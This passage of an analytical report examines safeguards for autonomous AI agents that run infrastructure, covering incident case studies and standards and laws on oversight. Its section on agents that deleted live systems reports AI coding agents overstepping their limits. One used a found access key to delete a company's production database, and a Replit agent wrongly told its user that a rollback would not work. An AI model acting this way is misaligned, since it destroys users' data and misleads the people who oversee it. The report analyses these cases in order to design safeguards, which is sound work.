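| What Malik reports | What Malik leaves out |
|---|---|
| Agents resolve over 90% of well-understood failures | The number of incidents, and the share that are well understood |
| Needless repairs occur in under 5% of cases | The number of repairs, and how many needed repairs were done wrongly |
| Rollbacks follow "a small percentage" of attempts, all within the time allowed | The percentage and the time allowed |
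| No action exceeded its predicted reach | How wide the predictions were |
| There were no critical incidents | What counts as critical, and over how many actions |

The 90% figure applies to the easiest group. Malik says only that the agents resolve most incidents across all supported categories, and many kinds of incident are not supported. If the supported categories made up 40% of incidents and agents resolved 70% of those (both figures are invented), people would still handle 72% of all incidents.

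The claim of "zero critical incidents" is also narrow, since Malik explains it as meaning that no potentially harmful action reached production without appropriate verification. A verified action can still do harm. Malik adds that the needless repairs had no effect that customers could see. But without a count of actions, readers can't tell how low the rate of critical incidents was. By the rule of three, even 3,000 repairs without a critical incident would leave a rate of 1 in 1,000 plausible.

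The missing rollback rate matters most for judging the safeguards. A "small percentage" could mean 0.1% or 10%, and either figure would count only the bad repairs that the check caught. It is also unclear what the agents may do that rollback cannot reverse. Malik states as a principle that all actions must be reversible, but includes a risk class for destructive actions and does not say whether agents may ever take them.

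### Data-centre cooling and its successors

Learned control of physical equipment is older than LLM agents. In 2016 Google introduced an AI system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and operators applied them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controls the cooling directly.

Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discards any action that it has low confidence in or that would break the operators' safety constraints. It then sends the best remaining actions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own constraints.

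If the AI breaks a constraint, the control system moves smoothly to a neutral state to avoid jolting the equipment. Operators can switch the cooling from AI control to conventional rules at any time. As in the Simplex architecture, a simpler controller is always ready to take over, so recovery does not depend on restoring an earlier state.

Google also kept the AI to a narrower range of settings than the plant could handle, which reduced the possible savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable, but they don't report how often it broke a constraint, how often it fell back to the neutral state or how often an operator took over. At one decision every five minutes, a single data centre would have produced about 79,000 decisions in that time, so Google should have had enough data to report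 these figures.

Little detail about the data-centre system has appeared since. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, without a public first-hand source. In the fullest follow-up, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar method at two other sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and the conventional controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

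The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings. Software can guarantee the limits on actions, because it can check an action before sending it. Meeting the limits on readings depends on predicting how the plant will respond, and the AI sometimes broke them, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some of the limits on readings turned out to be too tight for either controller to meet. The building's own control system could also alter an action that failed its safety checks.

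Luo and colleagues report several problems. The limits on actions sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action, so the engineers had to work out with the building managers which limits were necessary. Temperature sensors drifted, and their readings then jumped when somebody recalibrated them. The model's predictions of energy use also tended not to account for its own actions, because the old controller had rarely varied its settings and the training data showed little of their effect. This problem didn't show up in the average prediction error, so the engineers wrote separate tests to detect it.

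They also did not let the AI decide the order in which the chillers take turns running. The effects of that decision play out over weeks, while those of most of the other decisions appear much sooner. Such a long delay is a good reason to exclude even a harmless action from an AI's scope, because nobody can check the result promptly.

In 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that several AI agents were working at a more hazardous plant, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The agents control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. These gases typically include hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous, so a serious mistake could hurt people. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, tested them, and put them into service in three phases.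 It connected them to the plant's existing control system so that the system's safety functions would still apply. Initial results showed that the plant used 10–15% less steam and 10–15% less amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The best public account of automation failing at scale is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which concerns conventional software, not a learned model. It explains how, on 19 October 2025, programs at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

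Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. In Northern Virginia, the sequence went wrong like this:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, started applying it and ran into unusual delays.
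2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every address.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not repeat it.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans. One of these was the plan now in use.
5. The main address no longer pointed to any server.

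The automation could not repair the damage because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and finished restoring the records by hand after two hours and 37 minutes.

Repeating the check at the moment of writing would probably have stopped the old plan. A rule against deleting the plan in use would have kept some addresses in place, even if outdated. The first mistake is easy to repeat in other systems, such as Auralink, whose printed main loop checks one action at the start and then runs a script of several steps.

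Restoring the addresses did not end the outage. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew its connection to each one, and there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers got the system working again by manually limiting the rate of incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

Hours later, new servers went into service before their network settings had reached them, so they failed health checks even when the equipment was sound. These failures triggered an automatic response that took load-balancer capacity out of service, including some that was healthy. Customers got connection errors where too little capacity remained. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off the automatic response.

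AWS announced a "velocity control" for this last problem, which will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger the response. Limiting capacity rather than the number of actions makes sense because a single action may remove a lot of capacity. AWS did not publish the limit.

The new control would not have prevented the original failure, because one deletion was enough to empty the record. To prevent a repeat, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor automation worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against wrong plans.

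### AI agents that deleted live systems

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

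The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated the deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access key on the user's computer and sent Railway a single delete command. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered keys with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a key didn't make clear which one to choose.

Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that users could roll them back. The agent used the programming interface, which deleted the database immediately. The same command made the backups look unavailable. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

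Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data came back, apparently in full. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion, however the command is sent, including deletions of backups. An undo feature built into the website protects only people who use the website, so a safeguard should be as close as possible to what it protects.

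In December 2025, a system used by Amazon's customers was interrupted for 13 hours, and the cause is disputed. Reuters, summarising the Financial Times, reports that engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejects this account and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It also denies the newspaper's report of a second outage.

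The two sides disagree more about blame than about the missing safeguard. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The permissions would have allowed that, but a person might not have chosen to delete a live environment. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which it could have done before.

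In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to a user named Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Operators should therefore not rely on an agent to say whether its action can be undone. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

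### Which safeguards were missing

| Case | Missing safeguard | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AWS addresses | A fresh check before writing, and protection for the plan in use | By hand, in under three hours for the addresses |
| AWS load balancers | A limit on how much capacity the automation could remove | By hand, after engineers turned the automation off |
| PocketOS | A narrower key, and an undo period on the interface the agent used | Data apparently restored in full |
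| Cost Explorer | Narrower permissions, and review by a second person | Service restored, after 13 hours according to the Financial Times |
| Replit | Separation of test and live databases | Data restored by the user |

In the three cases with AI agents, the agent had access to something its task did not require. A strict action scope would have prevented all three. A cap on repeated actions would probably have prevented none of them, since a single decision to delete was enough in each. Rate limits are still useful, as the case of the AWS load balancers, which had none, shows.

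These cases are a biased sample, though, because reporters cover an agent that deletes a company's database but not one that a rate limit stops at its fourth attempt. The incidents can show which missing safeguards cause trouble, but not how often existing safeguards prevent it.

### How far software failures apply to physical plants

Some of these mistakes could happen in any plant. A controller can act on a check that is no longer valid, or hold permissions it doesn't need. Automatic protection can also make a shortage worse by disconnecting equipment, as it did with the AWS load balancers and with the generators in the Iberian blackout.

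The comparison between databases and physical infrastructure does not hold for recovery. The databases were restored because a copy of the data still existed, but a burnt transformer cannot be restored from a copy. Railway's 48-hour delay also works only because a deletion can usually wait, whereas a controller that has to cool a reactor cannot hold its command for two days to allow for objections.

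A plant may be better protected in another respect. Railway's interface carried out any delete command that came with a valid key. A chemical plant's interlocks respond to the plant's condition, whoever sent the command. This is why a bad series of decisions in the Tennessee Eastman simulations ended in a shutdown, which is expensive but much better than a burst vessel. The protection holds only while the agent cannot change the interlocks. Anyone judging by software incidents would therefore probably overestimate how far one bad command would get in a well-protected plant, and underestimate the harm from the few that get through.

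Real failure data from plants would be much better evidence, but there is very little of it. Public collections of AI incidents depend on volunteers and press coverage. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined two of the main ones. In the first, media, entertainment, sports and arts accounted for 193 of 905 incidents, and neither energy nor telecoms was among the seven largest sectors. In the second, four named people had submitted about half of the incidents. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an AI agent reportedly deleting the finished season of a Swedish reality show. Such collections are more likely to include that incident than one in which an agent ran a pump dry.

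The few data-centre operators with experience of specialised AI also rarely share their results, for fear of losing a competitive advantage, according to Uptime Institute (2026), which surveys operators every year. It finds that the lack of public case studies is slowing adoption. Only 31% of operators would let a properly trained AI adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment.

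Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. The industry still usually cites the reduction of up to 40% in cooling energy that Google reported in 2016, when people carried out the AI's recommendations themselves.

No operator of a learned controller in a physical plant appears to have published a full count of the controller's actions, blocked commands, rollbacks and operator takeovers. These numbers should not be hard to collect. Malik's system already tracks how often it rolls back a repair and how often people overrule it, because it uses both figures to set the agents' level of authority.

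## Do laws, standards or official guidance require such limits?

None of the main texts on AI, functional safety or grid operation prohibits an AI system from ordering high-voltage switching. Cherifi's ban is a design choice, though several official texts support it indirectly. They advise against letting LLMs make safety decisions, require qualified people in control rooms, or require evidence that would be hard to produce for an LLM. National electrical-safety laws and utilities' own switching rules may be stricter.

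The closest thing to a binding ban on automated high-voltage switching is OSHA's rule that only the worker in charge may release a line on which a crew is working. An operator would breach the rule if its AI agent closed the breaker before that release, but the same would be true if a person closed it.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most direct official statement about LLMs comes from CISA and its partner agencies. In a table of risks, they write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information.

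The agencies define safety as physical safety, but they don't define "safety decision". Closing a breaker on a line where somebody may be working must be a safety decision, and reconnecting a charger's data link is not. Ending a charging session is harder to classify, because it also opens the contactors.

The agencies' objection does not extend to protection relays. They define AI broadly enough to include some fixed logic, such as certain safety systems, but they aim the guidance at machine learning, LLMs and AI agents. This is close to the distinction between designed logic and learned judgement that makes the switching ban defensible. The guidance also places LLMs in business networks, away from the machinery, but this is weaker support for the ban because it describes typical use and does not set a limit.

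The section on oversight (4.1) recommends that operators:

- list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and give it an identity distinct from human users;
- define a known good state and thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore the system from a backup;
- involve people in critical decisions, and be cautious where AI directly influences control, because problems can grow before anyone notices;
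- learn how often the system raises false alarms, compared with how often real faults occur;
- prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI lasting access to it.

The advice on false alarms matters most for rare faults. Suppose one reading in 1,000 shows a real fault, and a detector catches every fault but also flags 1% of healthy readings. It will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. If an agent acts on every alarm, most of its repairs will be needless, even though the detector classifies 99% of readings correctly.

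Auralink cannot fully follow the last recommendation, because an agent that repairs chargers needs a way to send them commands. The agencies allow for such systems, but elsewhere in the guidance they tell operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop.

Section 4.2, on failsafe mechanisms, recommends that an AI system be able to fail without disrupting critical operations and that staff have procedures for bypassing or replacing it. Operators should also update their safety and incident plans to cover the new ways the AI can fail. Other passages recommend setting thresholds that trigger a fallback to conventional automation or manual control.

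This resembles the Simplex architecture more than rollback, because rollback may leave the AI in charge. The agencies mention neither rate limits nor high-voltage switching, and the whole document is voluntary.

### What functional-safety standards demand

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as an interlock that keeps a charger's contactors open while its cabinet door is open. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, each with a target for the maximum likelihood of dangerous failures.

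| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Functions needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

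It would be hard for a model that changes every week to qualify for even the middle levels on its operating record. Cherifi's example network of 10,000 stations accumulates 1.68 million station-hours a week. By the rule of three, a week without a dangerous failure could still be consistent with a failure rate as high as one per 560,000 station-hours, which meets only level 1.

A good record would not be enough. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, so IEC 61508 also prescribes methods for specifying, writing and checking it, with stricter demands at higher safety integrity levels. The 2010 edition lists the use of AI to correct faults as a possible technique. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at level 1 and advises against it at levels 2 to 4. Designers may still use it at those levels, but they should justify the choice and agree it with the safety assessor.

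These requirements apply to safety functions, which most of Auralink's repairs are not. IEC 61508 has a different rule for ordinary control systems, similar to Cherifi's "whatever the confidence". If engineers have not developed a control system as a safety system, they may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, however good its record.

Suppose Auralink were such a system and could operate the contactors. The 10,000 stations together run for 87.6 million hours a year, so even at the best rate its designers could claim, there would be 876 dangerous failures a year. If an independent interlock had to stop each one, a level 2 interlock at the weak end of its range would miss about nine a year, and a level 3 interlock at the weak end of its range would miss slightly less than one. These figures do not depend on the agent's confidence score.

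A new edition of IEC 61508 will deal with AI more directly. The 61508 Association, an industry group that helps to revise the standard, expects it in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The IEC registered the final draft of the software part in June 2026, but the 2010 edition is still the published one.

The new edition draws on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 that sorts AI technology into three classes:

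- **Class I:** existing functional-safety standards are enough to develop and review it.
- **Class II:** they are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give the necessary assurance.
- **Class III:** nobody can yet identify such methods.

According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft of Part 1 applies on its own to class I, and together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a newer specification on functional safety and AI, to class II. The draft of the software part that BSI published for comment also mentions class III. It is unclear from published project records whether TS 22440 is finished. The ISO/IEC records for its third part, which gives worked examples, show only that a voting period closed in April 2026.

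A small, fixed neural network that recognises faults from current and voltage might fit class II. An LLM that reads manuals and chooses a repair is probably in class III, because nobody can list the cases it must handle or check its reasoning against a complete specification.

The technical report also classifies AI by how a system uses it. The strictest category covers AI that makes automatic decisions within a safety function, and a less strict one covers AI that designers have separated from safety functions so that it cannot affect them. Designers would have a good case for placing a charger agent in the less strict category if it had no connection to the contactors or interlocks. This gives them a practical reason to exclude switching, since it is much easier to show that an agent cannot operate a contactor than that it will always operate one correctly.

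### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including electricity supply. The Act permits high-risk systems but requires their providers to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

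| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether weekly retraining like Auralink's would count as a significant design change if the software around the model stayed the same.

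### Would a charger-repair agent count as high-risk?

An AI system run by an ordinary charging company would probably not count as high-risk under EU rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set three conditions for that classification. The AI must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical.

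| Condition | Agent that repairs a charging company's stations | Agent that switches lines for a critical grid company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component | Doubtful | Likely, if it switches to prevent harm |
| Electricity supply | The list does not name charging | Yes |
| User identified as critical | Only if a member state has done so | Yes |

The first condition is the hardest to judge. Under the Omnibus, systems intended solely for automation or service efficiency have no safety function, which fits an agent that restores lost data connections. But in the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), safety components also include those whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that could close contactors at the wrong moment might meet that test even if its only purpose was to save a technician's visit.

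Under the draft guidelines, the definition is narrower and includes an AI system only if it performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting danger, preventing harm or triggering a safe stop. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, two months before the amended definition became law, and no final version seems to have appeared. If the guidelines and the Act conflict, the Act prevails.

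Auralink's smallest model has a protective role. The European Commission would assess connected AI components, explicitly including AI agents, as a single system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so the larger models could also count as high-risk. A separate interlock that could prevent the harm would weigh against classifying them that way.

The second condition is clearer. The Commission's list for electricity covers supply, distribution, transmission, generation, market operation, demand response, aggregation and storage. A company that only runs chargers doesn't obviously do any of these. One that also adjusts charging to help balance the grid might be providing demand response, but a member state would still have to identify it as critical. The same software could therefore be high-risk for one customer and not for another, even though a contactor could injure a technician just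 as severely in either case.

AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by EU product law, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an assessment by an outside body. A charger with a mobile modem might be covered as radio equipment, but an agent that only repairs connections is unlikely to meet these conditions.

### What the Commission's examples leave open

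The European Commission's help page *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples for electricity, including a tool that predicts outages and warns the control centre. The tool is not high-risk, partly because it doesn't act by itself. A wrong warning alone would not cause an outage.

Two other examples are hard to reconcile. AI that detects unusual patterns in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. The difference may be how critical the decisions are, but a control-room tool could easily fit both descriptions.

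None of the electricity examples describes AI that operates switches. The principles suggest that an AI connecting reactors to prevent dangerous overvoltage would be high-risk if a critical grid company used it. Requiring a person to approve each action would not change that, because the draft guidelines classify a system by its purpose. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory.

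### Human oversight under the Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article does not require anyone to approve each action beforehand. An agent that repairs equipment autonomously could comply if a trained operator watches it and has a working stop control.

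That suits a protocol reset much better than closing a breaker, which can injure someone immediately. Effective oversight of such an action has to come before the command, so a provider might reasonably conclude that Article 14 requires prior approval for it. A regulator might agree, but the article does not state this requirement.

The Act also calls for high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans, but it does not prescribe automatic rollback. Detailed technical standards could fill such gaps, but European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

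Once the duties apply, providers will have to report serious incidents, which could produce some of the failure data that operators have not published. The definition covers death, serious injury and serious harm to property or the environment, but it covers disruption to infrastructure only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible". A wrong switching operation that blacked out a town for an hour and hurt nobody might therefore go unreported.

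### Who may give switching instructions in North America?

NERC's reliability standards are binding in the United States and much of Canada. They apply mainly to equipment at 100,000 volts or more, so they don't cover car chargers or most local distribution lines.

The standards require companies that run the grid in real time to staff their control positions with NERC-certified operators. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, and an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. Anyone who receives such an instruction by voice generally has to repeat it back. A grid company therefore cannot simply replace its certified operators with an AI agent.

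But NERC's standards allow protection relays and remedial action schemes to operate breakers without a person sending each command. The reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, must review each new or functionally modified remedial action scheme before it enters service, and planners must evaluate it again at least every five years.

A learned model could in principle be part of such a scheme, but it would have to pass the same review, and reviewers would want to know what it does in each condition. If retraining counted as a functional modification, a model retrained every week would need a new review every week, so its owner would have to freeze it. A frozen model with a defined task is much closer to designed logic than Auralink's agent is.

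Grid operators describe a more limited role for AI than autonomous control. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations. A certified person then issues the instruction, so the existing rules still work. If operators came to accept every recommendation without checking it, as many users of AI coding agents do, the operators would still formally comply with the rules, but the rules would no longer ensure human review.

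### How the texts treat the four safeguards

| Text | Action scope | Rate limit | Rollback | Excluded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance (voluntary) | Recommends safe operating bounds | Not mentioned | Recommends a known good state and a fallback to simpler control | Advises against safety decisions by LLMs |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition (voluntary unless a law or contract requires it) | Requires a specification for each safety function | None for AI agents | No general requirement; safety functions bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there | Advises against AI fault correction at levels 2 to 4 |
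| EU AI Act (binding, but high-risk duties start in December 2027) | Requires a stated purpose and risk management | Not mentioned | People must be able to reverse outputs and stop the system | None for switching |
| NERC standards (binding on the main grid) | Require a review of each remedial action scheme | None for AI agents | No general requirement | Only certified people may fill operator positions |

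The clearest gap in the official and proposed rules discussed so far is rate limits. Only Smith and Pai's lapsed networking draft sets numerical limits for AI agents. The omission is partly reasonable, because no single number would suit both a charging network and a refinery. A regulator could instead require each operator to set its own limit, justify it and record when the agent reaches it.
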